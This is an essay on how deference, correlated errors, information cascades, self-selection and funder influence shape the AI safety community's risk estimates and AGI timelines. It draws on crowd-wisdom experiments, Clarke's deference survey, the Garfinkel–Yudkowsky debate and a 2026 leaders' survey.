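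If Charlie averages his own 0.4 with the two numbers he has heard, he will also report 0.6. The average of the reports then rises to 0.67, and Adam's opinion has two-thirds of the weight. Judging by the tree alone, two of the three thought it probably wasn't an oak, but now all three say it probably is. Beatrice's 0.6 was a sensible credence, given that she knew only Adam's view and her own. Charlie should have said 0.53, but he couldn't have worked that out without knowing that Beatrice had averaged her view with Adam's.

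Deference can make the average of the same three opinions too high or too low, depending on who speaks first. Suppose three researchers have independent impressions of p(doom) of 25%, 5% and 5%, which average 11.7%. If the most worried one speaks first and the others defer as Beatrice and Charlie did, they report 25%, 15% and 15%, an average of 18.3%. If the most worried one speaks last, they report 5%, 5% and 11.7%, an average of 7.2%. In both cases they seem to agree more than they do, because their reports are at most 10 percentage points apart while their impressions were 20 points apart.

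A listener could correct for this by asking where each number came from. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, tested whether people do this. They gave 240 people in the United States made-up news articles about whether Japan's economy would continue to improve. Some read four optimistic articles and one pessimistic one, each citing a different expert. Others read five similar articles, but the four optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A comparison group read just one optimistic article and one pessimistic one.

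On a 100-point scale, people who read about four optimistic experts were 15 points more confident in the economy than the comparison group. People who read about the same expert four times were 13 points more confident, and the two-point difference could easily be due to chance. They were quite good at recalling which experts the articles had cited, so they hadn't simply missed the repetition.

People may trust a repeated expert because four journalists choosing the same economist suggests she is unusually good. Yousif and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing the journalists with students writing essays about a Swedish tax, and got almost the same result. In another version, half the participants said beforehand that articles with separate sources were more believable. Even their confidence rose 14 points when a single expert was repeated, compared with 20 points when there were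 four different experts. With only about 80 people, the comparison may have been too small to confirm a real difference, but the gap is small for people who had just said they found separate sources more believable. Later experiments found that people discount repetition more when someone stresses that the other sources worked independently.

People were much better at discounting repeated sources when the question was whether a bear had appeared at a local high school. Four articles quoting four witnesses raised their confidence by 23 points, while four articles quoting the same witness raised it by only 4. Estimating AI risk is much more like forecasting Japan's economy than judging whether a bear appeared. Five articles giving AI researchers' median of 5% may all describe one survey, and five giving superforecasters' 0.38% may all describe one tournament.

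### Fifty people, two opinions

Opinions can overlap even when nobody defers, because people who read the same books and talk to the same friends tend to make the same mistakes. The correlation between two people's errors, r, is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always make the same ones. If n people have equally large errors, with variance σ², and every pair has correlation r, then the variance of the error in their average is

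σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n.

The average of m independent people would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of opinions, which is the number of independent people whose average would be just as accurate:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

With 50 people and a correlation of 0.5, m is 50/25.5, or about two.

| Correlation between people's errors | 10 people | 50 people | 1,000 people |
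|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

Adding more people soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent estimates can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between people's estimates. Someone who treats 50 estimates with a correlation of 0.5 as independent will think their average is about five times as precise as it is.

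Nobody can measure r, the correlation between people's errors, for p(doom), because that would require many similar questions with known answers. If r were 0.5, the 59 safety leaders who answered the February 2026 survey would provide about as much information as two independent people. If it were 0.1, they would provide as much as nearly nine. Deference raises r, but a shared reading list can also raise it.

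A shared mistake can also make a group too relaxed, as when the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Adding a thousand forecasters who thought about AI in the same way would have produced much the same forecasts, but with misleading precision.

### Following the people in front

An information cascade occurs when people each follow those before them and so stop adding their own evidence. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons perfectly and nobody cares about fitting in.

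Their model covers any yes-or-no choice that people make one after another. Suppose the choice is whether to work on AI safety, which is worthwhile only if the danger is serious. The chance that it is serious starts at 50%. Each person studies the question and reaches a private judgment with a 70% chance of being right. They can see what earlier people chose, but not what those people privately thought.

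Dana chooses first and follows her own judgment, so Eli can tell from her choice what she thought. If he agrees with her, he makes the same choice. If he disagrees, their two judgments cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose they both join, and Farah, who is next, privately thinks that the danger isn't serious. Dana must have thought it was, and Eli probably did, so Farah should still put the chance at 57% and join. But since she would have joined whatever she privately thought, the next person learns nothing from her choice. That person is in the same position as Farah, and so is everyone after them. If Dana and Eli had chosen differently from each other, their choices would have cancelled out and Farah would have been in the same position as Dana.

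After Dana and Eli have chosen, there is a 59.5% chance that a cascade has begun on the right choice, a 19.5% chance that one has begun on the wrong choice, and a 21% chance that the process starts again. Because it restarts until a cascade begins, 19.5/79 of cascades, or about a quarter, are wrong. The chance that no cascade has begun by the tenth person is about 1 in 2,400.

One person deciding alone would be wrong 30% of the time, so a queue of a thousand does only slightly better. If 50 people instead voted on their private judgments, the majority would be wrong about 0.09% of the time, and the vote would tie about 0.14% of the time. The thousand people in the queue have far more information between them than those 50, but they reveal almost none of it.

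If Dana and Eli both joined, nobody who joined after them has added any evidence. Seeing a thousand people join in a row then justifies a credence of only about 75% that the danger is serious, though an outsider who sees this may feel almost certain.

Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. In this example, one new piece of public evidence against the crowd's choice, no stronger than one person's private judgment, would be enough to make people follow their own judgments again. Bikhchandani and colleagues use this fragility to explain why fashions and social attitudes sometimes change suddenly.

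The model fits choices like taking a job better than it fits stated estimates of p(doom), because a number reveals more than a yes or no. If Farah had to state her credence, she would say 57% if she privately disagreed with the others and 88% if she agreed, so the next person could work out what she thought. When people only choose whether to join a field, others can't tell a credence of 57% from one of 88%.

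Cascades can also lead people to ignore a danger. In 2015, Matthews took the silence of mainstream computer scientists as a reason not to worry about AI. Some of those scientists may have kept quiet because everyone else did, in which case their silence was much weaker evidence than it seemed. The May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI could then be an example of a cascade breaking. But ChatGPT had come out six months earlier and given everybody new evidence at once, so the signatories may simply have been responding to that.

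### One person with a large audience

The people who choose first have the most influence in a cascade, but audience size may matter more in an established community. Golub and Jackson (2007), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study people who repeatedly replace their opinion with a weighted average of the opinions around them. This model goes back to the statistician Morris DeGroot. The learning is naive because people don't account for the same opinion reaching them through several people.

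Suppose a well-known researcher puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and nine newcomers put it at 5%. The newcomers all listen to the researcher but not to each other, and each gives the researcher's view the same weight as their own. The researcher gives equal weight to their own view and the newcomers' average. After one exchange, all ten put the risk at 27.5%, although their starting estimates averaged only 9.5%.

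Each newcomer in this example gives equal weight to their own estimate and to that of the researcher, the only other person they can hear. Two peers would do the same, so no one is being especially deferential. Yet the researcher has as much influence on the result as all nine newcomers combined, and would still have as much if there were nine hundred. If the researcher had started at 1% and the newcomers at 20%, they would have agreed on 10.5%, well below the group's initial average of 18.1%.

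*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing when naive averaging is safe. If the first estimates are centred on the truth, a growing crowd stays wise only if the largest share of influence held by any one person shrinks towards zero. The researcher's share stays at one half however many newcomers arrive. Funders can also have a large share, since people who want grants have a reason to listen to them.

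### Do groups get worse when people see each other's answers?

Experiments agree that people's answers move closer together when they can see each other's, but disagree about whether the group becomes less accurate.

In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues put 144 students into groups of 12 and paid them for accurate answers to factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland had recorded in 2006. The students answered each question five times. On some questions, they saw the group's average or everyone's individual answers between attempts, and on others they saw nothing. They sat in separate cubicles and couldn't talk, so nobody could argue or apply pressure.

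When students saw other people's answers, their own answers moved closer together, but the group's error hardly fell. The true answer ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, and sometimes outside it. The students still became more confident than when they answered alone.

The students themselves benefited from seeing each other's numbers. Lorenz and colleagues use the identity that, for any set of estimates, the squared error of the group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their estimates. For Adam and Beatrice that variance is 0.04, so Oliver's error was 0.04 lower than the average of theirs. If people's answers move closer together while the group's error stays the same, the members must therefore have become more accurate on average. The harm was to anyone who later took the narrow range of the students' answers as a sign that the truth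 was close by.

In 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reported that social influence could also make a group's average more accurate. They recruited 1,360 people online and put most of them into networks of 40 to answer questions such as how many sweets were in a jar. In networks where everyone had the same number of connections, the spread of answers shrank by 43% and the error of the group's average fell by 10%. People who started closer to the truth changed their answers less, so the group's average moved towards theirs.

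In the other networks, one randomly chosen person had far more connections than anyone else. The error of the group's average fell by 43% when that person's first answer pulled the group towards the truth, and rose by 19% when it pulled the group away. In a later experiment with financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate after seeing other people's forecasts, but the group's average didn't.

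In *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, Centola (2022) says the key network property for the wisdom of crowds is centralisation, the extent to which a few people hold most of the influence. But Almaatouq and colleagues reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people in total and found that the pattern of first guesses matters as well. Groups did better with equal influence when the guesses were spread fairly evenly around the middle, but better with unequal influence when a few guesses were far too high.

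Very inaccurate guesses can pull a plain average far from the true value. Switzerland recorded 198 murders in 2006, but the students' first guesses averaged 838. A randomly chosen leader would probably have been closer, because few of the students had guessed so high. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) had already argued from a simulation that whether influence helps or harms can't be determined without knowing how varied and how accurate the group was at the start.

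Estimates of AI risk are skewed as well, which is why AI researchers' mean in 2023 was more than three times their median. But a few dominant voices may not help AI safety, because people disagree about whether the high estimates are mistakes like the students' wild guesses. The groups that Becker and his colleagues studied also improved because the more accurate people held firm, perhaps because they could tell that their guesses were good. Nobody gets that kind of feedback on human extinction, so people who hold firm about AI risk may just be stubborn.

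### Who joins and who stays

A community's average estimate can drift even if nobody influences anybody. Suppose 100 people look into AI risk, and 60 put it at 1%, 30 at 10% and 10 at 50%. The average is 8.6%. People who are more worried are more likely to make a career of it, so say 3 of the 60, 9 of the 30 and 8 of the 10 join the field. The average among these 20 members is about 25%. If the 3 members at 1% then lose interest and leave, the average rises to about 29% without anyone having changed their mind.

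Deference then adds to the effect of selection. A newcomer who defers to the members moves towards 25% or 29%, because they don't hear from the other 80 people who looked into the question. Those people don't go to the conferences or answer the surveys, and most of them probably never wrote down why they weren't persuaded.

In other groups, selection can instead lead to lower estimates of the risk. People who think that AI will probably cause a catastrophe may refuse to help build it, so a survey of the people who build it will miss some of the most worried. Superforecasters earn their title on short-term questions, where predicting little change is often right, so the selection may favour people who are slow to expect an upheaval.

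But a self-selected group isn't necessarily wrong. Most people who study epidemics think that epidemics are dangerous, and they may have chosen the work because they understood the danger sooner than others. It helps to know what people believed when they joined. A researcher who joined as a sceptic and was persuaded by the arguments is better evidence for a high estimate than one who joined because they already had one.

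### A number without its reasons

*Dangers of deference* points out that a borrowed estimate comes without its reasons. As a result, deference can leave a group's average out of date. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that advanced AI will try to seize power and a 50% chance that nobody could stop it if it tried, which makes a 25% chance of catastrophe. Nine colleagues adopt the 25%. After seeing new experiments, the researcher lowers the first probability to 20%, so their estimate of catastrophe falls to 10%. Until the colleagues hear about the change, the group's average is 23.5%, even though the only member who understands the estimate has more than halved it.

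The group would also be slow to respond to alarming news. If the experiments had pointed to a 90% chance that AI would try to seize power, the researcher's estimate would have risen to 45%, but the group's average would have been only 27%.

The colleagues are also less likely to discover such evidence themselves. If you plan to adopt somebody else's number, you have little reason to look for information that might change it. *Dangers of deference* argues that a group whose members defer therefore takes in less new information and explores fewer possibilities than a group whose members don't. The problem gets worse if people choose whom to defer to based on whom others already defer to, because the most influential people then gain more influence whether or not they are right.

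People may even adopt beliefs that nobody holds, because they often have to guess what someone thinks from what that person does. A researcher who thinks a 5% chance of catastrophe is enough to justify a career spent preventing it may look to a student like someone who expects a catastrophe. An engineer who puts the risk at 30%, but works at an AI company in the hope of making the technology safer, may look like someone who isn't worried. A student who defers to the researcher would then be more worried about AI than the researcher is, and one who defers to the engineer would be less worried than the engineer is.

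A commenter on the post replied that delegating your beliefs also saves a lot of effort and probably makes you more accurate, as long as you delegate to mainstream thinkers rather than contrarians. Even according to the post, deferring often makes sense, because other people know more than you do about most things. Lorenz and colleagues' students also became more accurate individually by paying attention to each other, which supports the commenter. But deferring to the mainstream is hard on AI risk, where it isn't clear which experts are the mainstream. And even when deference helps the person who defers, it leaves the group with one fewer independent opinion.

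### Is 25% too high or too low?

AI safety leaders' answers in the February 2026 survey ranged from 5% to 95%, so deference has not brought them close to agreement. This is good evidence that they don't all copy the same person, though they may be less deferential than the people who look up to them.

However, a wide range of estimates doesn't guarantee many independent opinions. If 30 people adopted one thinker's estimate of 10% and another 29 adopted a different thinker's estimate of 60%, a survey would appear to show healthy disagreement among 59 people, even though their estimates came from only two. Quoting only the median also hides the range.

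Deference can raise or lower a community's estimate of the danger, depending on whether the people its members defer to started out more or less worried than the rest. If the most respected people had independent impressions of about 15%, and the others had started at 40% and come down out of respect for them, then removing the influence of deference would raise the community's estimate. You would need to know people's independent impressions to tell which had happened, and the survey didn't record them separately.

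The direction of selection's effect is easier to guess. Selection probably makes the field's estimate higher than the average among everyone who has seriously considered the question. A newcomer therefore has reason to lean somewhat below 25%, unless they think the people who left understood the arguments less well than the people who stayed. Learning that the leaders also defer to each other should make the newcomer less sure of the 25%, but gives no further reason to go lower.

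## Whom do AI safety researchers defer to?

Correcting a community's average for deference would require knowing who defers to whom. In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) surveyed 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Respondents named whoever they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on AI timelines, which are estimates of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. Those who relied on their independent impression could name themselves.

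"Myself" and Ajeya Cotra were the most popular answers, each at least twice as common as any other. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy and had written a long forecast of AI timelines in 2020. The next most common answers were Yudkowsky, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, and Holden Karnofsky, who helped to found Open Philanthropy. Each of those four was about twice as common as anyone further down. Clarke also tried giving three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, but this changed the order only slightly.

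### Five names, three groups

Clarke thought that some of these five people had highly correlated views because they relied on similar assumptions or arguments, and put Cotra, her report, Karnofsky and Christiano in one group. Yudkowsky was in another with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, and Kokotajlo was in a third by himself. Cotra's group had by far the most mentions, since she alone had at least twice as many as Yudkowsky or Kokotajlo.

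A respondent who named Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky may have learned little more than they would have from Cotra alone, because the three experts' views overlap. For example, Cotra chose not to examine in detail one study of how fast algorithms improve, so her report relied on Christiano's summary of it.

Clarke suspected that some of the people named less often deferred to someone in the main groups, which would mean there was more deference than the answers showed. Fewer respondents than Clarke expected named the forecasting site Metaculus or the surveys of AI researchers. Clarke was glad, because many of those researchers had given inconsistent answers and forecasting isn't their job. Lewis would probably have been less pleased, since the answers look rather like the deference to in-house thought leaders that he complained about in 2017.

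The survey has serious limits as a measure of the community. Anyone who saw the announcement could answer, so the 91 respondents may not be typical even of forum users. Respondents also gave only a ranking, so someone who put Cotra second might have given her view 45% of the weight or 5%. And nobody has defined how much checking a person must do before a borrowed belief counts as an independent impression, so of two people who had read half of Cotra's report, one could have answered "Cotra" and the other "myself".

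"Myself" is also a more flattering answer than naming someone else. Clarke thought people with their own views might have been keener to respond because having them is "cool". A commenter added that anonymity wouldn't solve this, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own, and suggested reading the results as showing whom people claim to defer to.

### One weak number in a popular forecast

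People who deferred to Cotra adopted a forecast with a median date of around 2050 for AI that could transform the world. The forecast estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, then how soon developers could afford that much. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) says that even dates in the early 2040s now feel late.

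Most of the method has held up well. The largest error was in the estimate of algorithmic progress, which reduces the computation needed to reach the same result. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but the actual figure was about 200%. Her main source was a single paper on image recognition, and she wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

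Together with some smaller errors, this meant that "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with more computing power, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. The forecast required roughly a trillionfold increase, which takes about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 years at the faster one. Everyone who adopted Cotra's date therefore adopted the same error of about a decade, in the same direction. She had told readers where the weak point was, but those who took only the date from her report would have missed the warning.

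A researcher's estimate can also change while people keep deferring to the same researcher. Two people who both answered "Cotra" in October 2022 might have meant 2050 and 2040, depending on when they last checked her estimate. Kokotajlo's estimates have kept changing too. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), his median date for an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its entire staff of human software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

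### The case against deferring to Yudkowsky

Cotra may have been the most popular choice on timelines, but the longest argument about deference has been over Yudkowsky's estimates of risk. In 2022 he wrote that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone and that people could hope at most to "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, who studies AI governance, worried that newcomers were becoming more frightened than the arguments justified because they respected Yudkowsky. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argued that people shouldn't defer to Yudkowsky on the risk any more than to anyone else who is clever and has thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low to middle single digits of percent, which he said was still extremely high.

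He gave six examples, which he acknowledged were cherry-picked. Two were predictions by Yudkowsky that had clearly failed. Until at least 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and wipe out humanity by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

The third came from a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a few programmers in a basement having some deep insights and writing an AI that could improve its own code and soon take over the world, all with very little computing power. Hanson thought that computing power and accumulated knowledge would matter more. On this point, AI has since developed much more as Hanson expected, though he also praised an AI project that now looks like a dead end.

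Garfinkel's other examples depend more on the reader's own opinions. He thought Yudkowsky's early arguments had important gaps, such as assuming a very sudden leap in AI abilities, and didn't justify the roughly 50% chance of doom that Yudkowsky remembers giving at the time. He also thought Yudkowsky had later relied too heavily on "coherence arguments", which use a theorem about rational choice to predict how advanced AI will behave. He complained that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken this mixed record into account.

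A commenter pointed out that the two clear failures both came from the very beginning of Yudkowsky's career, so they can't show a pattern that lasted for decades. Yudkowsky also argued that Cotra's AI timelines were too long, and Astral Codex Ten judges that he was basically right, even though the new approach to AI that he thought might shorten them hasn't appeared. On that question, people who deferred to Yudkowsky did better than people who deferred to the favourite in Clarke's survey. None of this tests his near-certainty that AI will kill everyone, the estimate Garfinkel was worried about.

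### A source of ideas or a source of probabilities

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, objected in the comments that anyone who enters a new field will have a mixed record. He argued that most people in AI safety have no embarrassing predictions because they never made any bold ones. Ngo thought that Yudkowsky was overconfident and that nobody should adopt his literal probabilities. But he thought that deference is mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky's record at finding important ideas was among the best in the world.

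Garfinkel replied that being an unusually original thinker is different from having unusually reliable credences. If the person who first proposed the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics were alive today, they wouldn't necessarily be the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theories, and some were early only because they were too easily convinced. Garfinkel still thought pioneers deserved some extra weight, other things being equal.

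This distinction seems right and answers most of Ngo's objection. If Yudkowsky was the first to notice a danger, that is an excellent reason to read him but a much weaker reason to believe his estimate of 99% over somebody else's 10%.

It is harder to answer Ngo's point that some people publish their independent impressions while others publish their all-things-considered views, and that the first group will usually look more extreme. Hinton would have quite different track records depending on whether a critic recorded his estimate of more than 50% or his estimate of 10 to 20%. If people defer to whoever looks best calibrated, they may choose those who were already deferring to others and stop listening to the people who supplied the ideas.

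Ngo also doubted that the exact probabilities affect many decisions. Suppose a research organisation's value depends on whether Yudkowsky's main claims are right, and he gives them a 90% chance while everyone else gives them 10%. If you halve his figure to 45% to allow for overconfidence, then give it 30% of the weight, you get 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.7 × 0.1, or about 20%. The organisation then looks twice as valuable as if you had ignored him, which is a small difference when everything else about it is so uncertain.

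Rohin Shah, who also works on AI safety, answered with an example where the difference is large. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of doom at 99.99%. At that figure, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone matters only in the one future in 10,000 that AI doesn't destroy. Shah put the risk from AI below 50%, so he would consider the same work over 5,000 times as valuable. Ngo guessed that Yudkowsky's real figure was nearer 95%, but even then Shah would value the work at least ten times as highly as Yudkowsky would.

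Ngo replied that you can't adopt one of Yudkowsky's opinions and ignore the rest. Yudkowsky also seemed to think that money could do very little about AI, so moving a biosecurity budget to AI wouldn't necessarily be following his advice. *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022) develops this into a different approach, in which you work out what you should do according to each worldview and look for a compromise between those recommendations, without averaging the probabilities. This works best for someone with a lot of money or time to divide. A newcomer choosing between a job in biosecurity and one in AI has only one career, so it matters a great deal to them whether the risk is 5% or 95%.

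### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel wrote that his post hadn't properly supported its main claim. He said he had given evidence against Yudkowsky's reliability but done little to weigh it against Yudkowsky's long experience, so he should have either defended the conclusion or presented the post as "some evidence". He also regretted not explaining how he had chosen the examples. He had once meant to show that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage, but found that he couldn't defend this and called the examples cherry-picked instead. Two commenters had suggested a more charitable reading of the coherence arguments, and he thought he might drop that example.

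He stood by his view that Yudkowsky's estimates were biased towards drama and that many people deferred to them. As evidence of this deference, he pointed to the strong reaction to the "dignity" post, which contained no significant new arguments. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had published hundreds of thousands of words of argument in the preceding months. Another doubted that many of the people who shared Yudkowsky's views had read those arguments. This commenter added that people can read the arguments on both sides and still defer to a confident, respected writer on how much weight to give each one, probably while thinking of the conclusion as their own.

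Another commenter thought the discussion had overlooked Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, who joined the field much later than Yudkowsky and reached about the same p(doom) for about the same reasons. Someone replied that a person who disagreed with Yudkowsky probably wouldn't have become director. Soares may well have worked through every step himself, but his agreement is still weaker evidence than that of a researcher who wasn't selected for agreeing.

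### Working on decision theory in 2016

People can also defer about what to work on, which Clarke's survey didn't cover. Cotton-Barratt (2022), in *Deferring*, separates this from deferring on questions of fact. Around 2016, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose between actions. When people asked why, Benson-Tilsen answered with a chain of reasoning about how decision theory would show which kinds of agents are possible and how to influence an AI's values. Benson-Tilsen (2025), in *The problem of graceful deference*, now thinks a better answer would have begun by saying that Yudkowsky worked on it, that it seemed interesting, and that Benson-Tilsen knew some mathematics.

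Benson-Tilsen still considers the longer explanation true and useful. But a colleague who heard it would have counted Benson-Tilsen as one more researcher persuaded by the arguments to work on decision theory, when the choice of topic had come largely from Yudkowsky.

Benson-Tilsen suspects that this kind of deference did a lot of harm. The field seems to have put too much into technical research and too little into "social victory", which means convincing everyone not to build artificial general intelligence. Benson-Tilsen blames this on many people following Yudkowsky at once and so making the same mistake.

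It is hard to know how much of this was due to deference. The field attracted people who liked mathematics and might have chosen technical work anyway, and before ChatGPT it would have been much harder to interest the public in the danger. Benson-Tilsen also argues that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else to make social victory possible, because his writing brought so many people to the problem. Even if he had an unhelpful influence on what his readers worked on, some of them would not have worked on the problem at all without him.

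Wei Dai, who proposed an influential decision theory of his own, questioned whether people had needed to defer to Yudkowsky at all. Dai thought several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes were obvious at the time, and had written against them. For example, Yudkowsky had hoped that a small, safety-minded team could win a race to build advanced AI, without worrying enough that this would inspire others to race. Nobody can become an expert on everything, but Dai thought that someone planning to spend a career on AI safety could have become an expert on these questions first.

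Benson-Tilsen answered that each of those questions could take up a career and that a young newcomer couldn't settle them all before starting work. Benson-Tilsen had also told dozens of newcomers between 2016 and 2019 to stop trying so hard to defer. Dai and Benson-Tilsen disagreed less than they seemed to, and much of their argument arose because Dai read the essay as a defence of deferring to Yudkowsky.

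Dai's most useful suggestion was to separate explaining the background to a problem from choosing a strategy. He thought Yudkowsky was good at explaining the background and that people mistakenly trusted him on strategy as well. Newcomers in 2016 could have learned the background from Yudkowsky and still asked several people with different views what to do about the problem. Dai also asked why so many people had missed the mistakes. He suggested that it may have been because they were young, because Yudkowsky had a confident style, and because an organisation Yudkowsky had founded was paying some of them. Benson-Tilsen agreed that wanting to defer is human nature, but had felt that being paid added to the obligation not to defer.

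### Fifty-nine leaders at a summit

Benson-Tilsen made a similar complaint about the belief that AGI is less than a decade away, calling it somewhat overconfident and less of a consensus than it seems. The 59 leaders in the February 2026 survey, who were about to attend the Summit on Existential Security, largely shared that belief. The survey defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median respondent thought there was a 50% chance of this by 2033, and 73% gave a date no later than 2035.

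| Question | Median | Middle half of answers | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year by which AGI is 50% likely | 2033 | 2031–2036 | 2027–2045 |
| Chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 14–50% | 5–95% |

The leaders agreed much more about when AGI would arrive than about how great the risk was. Those who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so differences in timelines account for about 6% of the variation in those estimates. The leaders' closer agreement on timelines might come from deference, but they had also all watched the same rapid progress.

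The leaders' priorities were almost the opposite of those Benson-Tilsen remembers from 2016. When asked which areas most needed significantly more resources, they favoured advocacy, policy and governance, pressure on companies, and relations between China and the United States. Only 15% chose technical safety research, which ranked tenth of the 14 areas. The question was about additional resources, so many may think technical research is vital but already better supplied. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on "AI-enabled human takeover", meaning people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state.

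One commenter thought the organisers had partly produced this last result. The organisers had mostly invited people from one cluster of opinion, with ties to effective altruism and a few shared offices. Prominent members of that cluster had written memos calling for more attention to AI-enabled takeover, which the organisers put on the reading list before polling the attendees. The results then appeared as the opinion of "leaders and key thinkers" in the whole field, although the commenter guessed that the cluster did only about 30% of the thinking about AI safety and existential risk.

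An organiser conceded that the guests were bound to share an interest in existential risk, that some talks and popular memos had stressed AI-enabled takeover, and that some people had read the memos before answering. But the organisers had soon begun ranking the memos by attendees' votes, and some of those they had first highlighted proved less popular than others. The organiser didn't have full data, but thought that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda, and that many had formed their views even earlier.

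The organisers could check this if they know when each person answered and first opened the memos. If those who answered before reading were just as keen on work against AI-enabled takeover, the reading list can't explain the result. It probably doesn't explain the 25% or the 2033 in any case, since the complaint was about memos on priorities.

The choice of whom to invite could have affected all the answers. A second commenter listed five other groups that care about existential risk, including MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development and academic machine learning researchers. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had been decently represented. The second commenter also suggested a stricter test, whether the organisers had invited each group's fiercest critics of the consensus, and guessed that the summit would score somewhere in the middle. A third commenter noted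 that people who think AGI is a long way off are also less likely to become AI safety leaders. Selection therefore probably makes the forecast dates for AGI earlier as well as the estimates of risk higher.

### How common is deference?

None of this shows how many AI safety researchers defer. Clarke's respondents could each name three sources, so the popularity of the answer "myself" doesn't show that many people ignored everyone else. The survey does show that a handful of thinkers had most of the influence among people who volunteered to answer questions about deference, though the names were more varied than Clarke had expected. The results also suggested to Clarke that someone who talked to a lot of people about timelines could have a surprisingly large effect on the community's beliefs.

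Surveys probably miss some deference, because people don't always recognise it in themselves. If asked in 2016 to justify working on decision theory, Benson-Tilsen would have given a good argument, and the interviewer might have recorded an independent view. An interviewer might make the same mistake with readers who studied Yudkowsky's arguments and then trusted him on how to weigh them.

Effective altruists may also look more deferential than other people because they talk about deference more. One forum user who had spent time among graduate students and law students doubted that those students deferred any less. The students would just say "I think X", the user wrote, while effective altruists were more likely to mention that they had got X from someone else. If that is right, Clarke's survey is partly a sign of good habits, since people in few other professions would think to ask whom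 they defer to.

Nobody seems to have repeated the survey since ChatGPT came out. The field has grown and many of its forecasts have changed, so the 2022 list is a poor guide to whom people follow now. The leaders who met in February 2026 are obvious candidates, but their survey didn't cover whom they themselves follow.

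## How do funders' opinions affect what AI safety researchers believe?

You can treat a colleague's estimate of a 25% risk of AI catastrophe as one opinion among many. But if that colleague also decides whether you get the funding to keep working, their estimate will affect you even if you think it is worthless as evidence.

Funders' beliefs affect which questions people study. Suppose a project will take 20 years to produce useful results, and will do so only if nobody has built AGI by then. A funder who thinks the chance of that is 50% will value the project five times as highly as one who thinks it is 10%. If the second funder has most of the money, hardly anyone will do such work, even if most researchers agree with the first. Grants also affect who stays in the field, because a researcher who loses one may have to find another job. And applicants who disagree with a funder may decide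 it is safer not to say so.

### Ten grantees who agree with their funder

Suppose a funder has a p(doom) of 30% and supports ten researchers. Five of them also say 30%, and the other five say 10%. Three years later, all ten of the funder's grantees say 30%.

The five researchers with lower estimates may have honestly deferred, raising their all-things-considered views because they decided the funder knew more than they did. They may instead be agreeing strategically, writing 30% in their applications while still believing 10%. Or the funder may have replaced them with five people who already believed 30%, in which case nobody has lied or changed their mind.

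In each case, an outsider sees ten people reporting 30%. Asking them for their independent impressions would reveal honest deference, and an anonymous survey might reveal strategic agreement. Neither would reveal selection, because the people who believed 10% are no longer in the group.

The funder can't easily tell either. If it had averaged its own 30% with the ten original opinions, it would have moved to about 21%. Instead, it hears 30% from everyone and may become more confident because of agreement that its own grants produced.

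Selection can be fair, since a funder that wants to reduce a danger has good reason to prefer people who think the work matters. A grantee can also work on a project that assumes a 30% risk while privately believing the risk is 10%. Cotton-Barratt wanted more of this kind of deference to authority.

### Who pays for AI safety research?

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. For most of its history it worked mainly as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It changed its name partly because it now advises other donors too, and Tuna told Stanford PACS (2026) that it directed over $200 million from them in 2025, across all its causes.

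Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) estimates how much each of 13 funders gives to AI safety:

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
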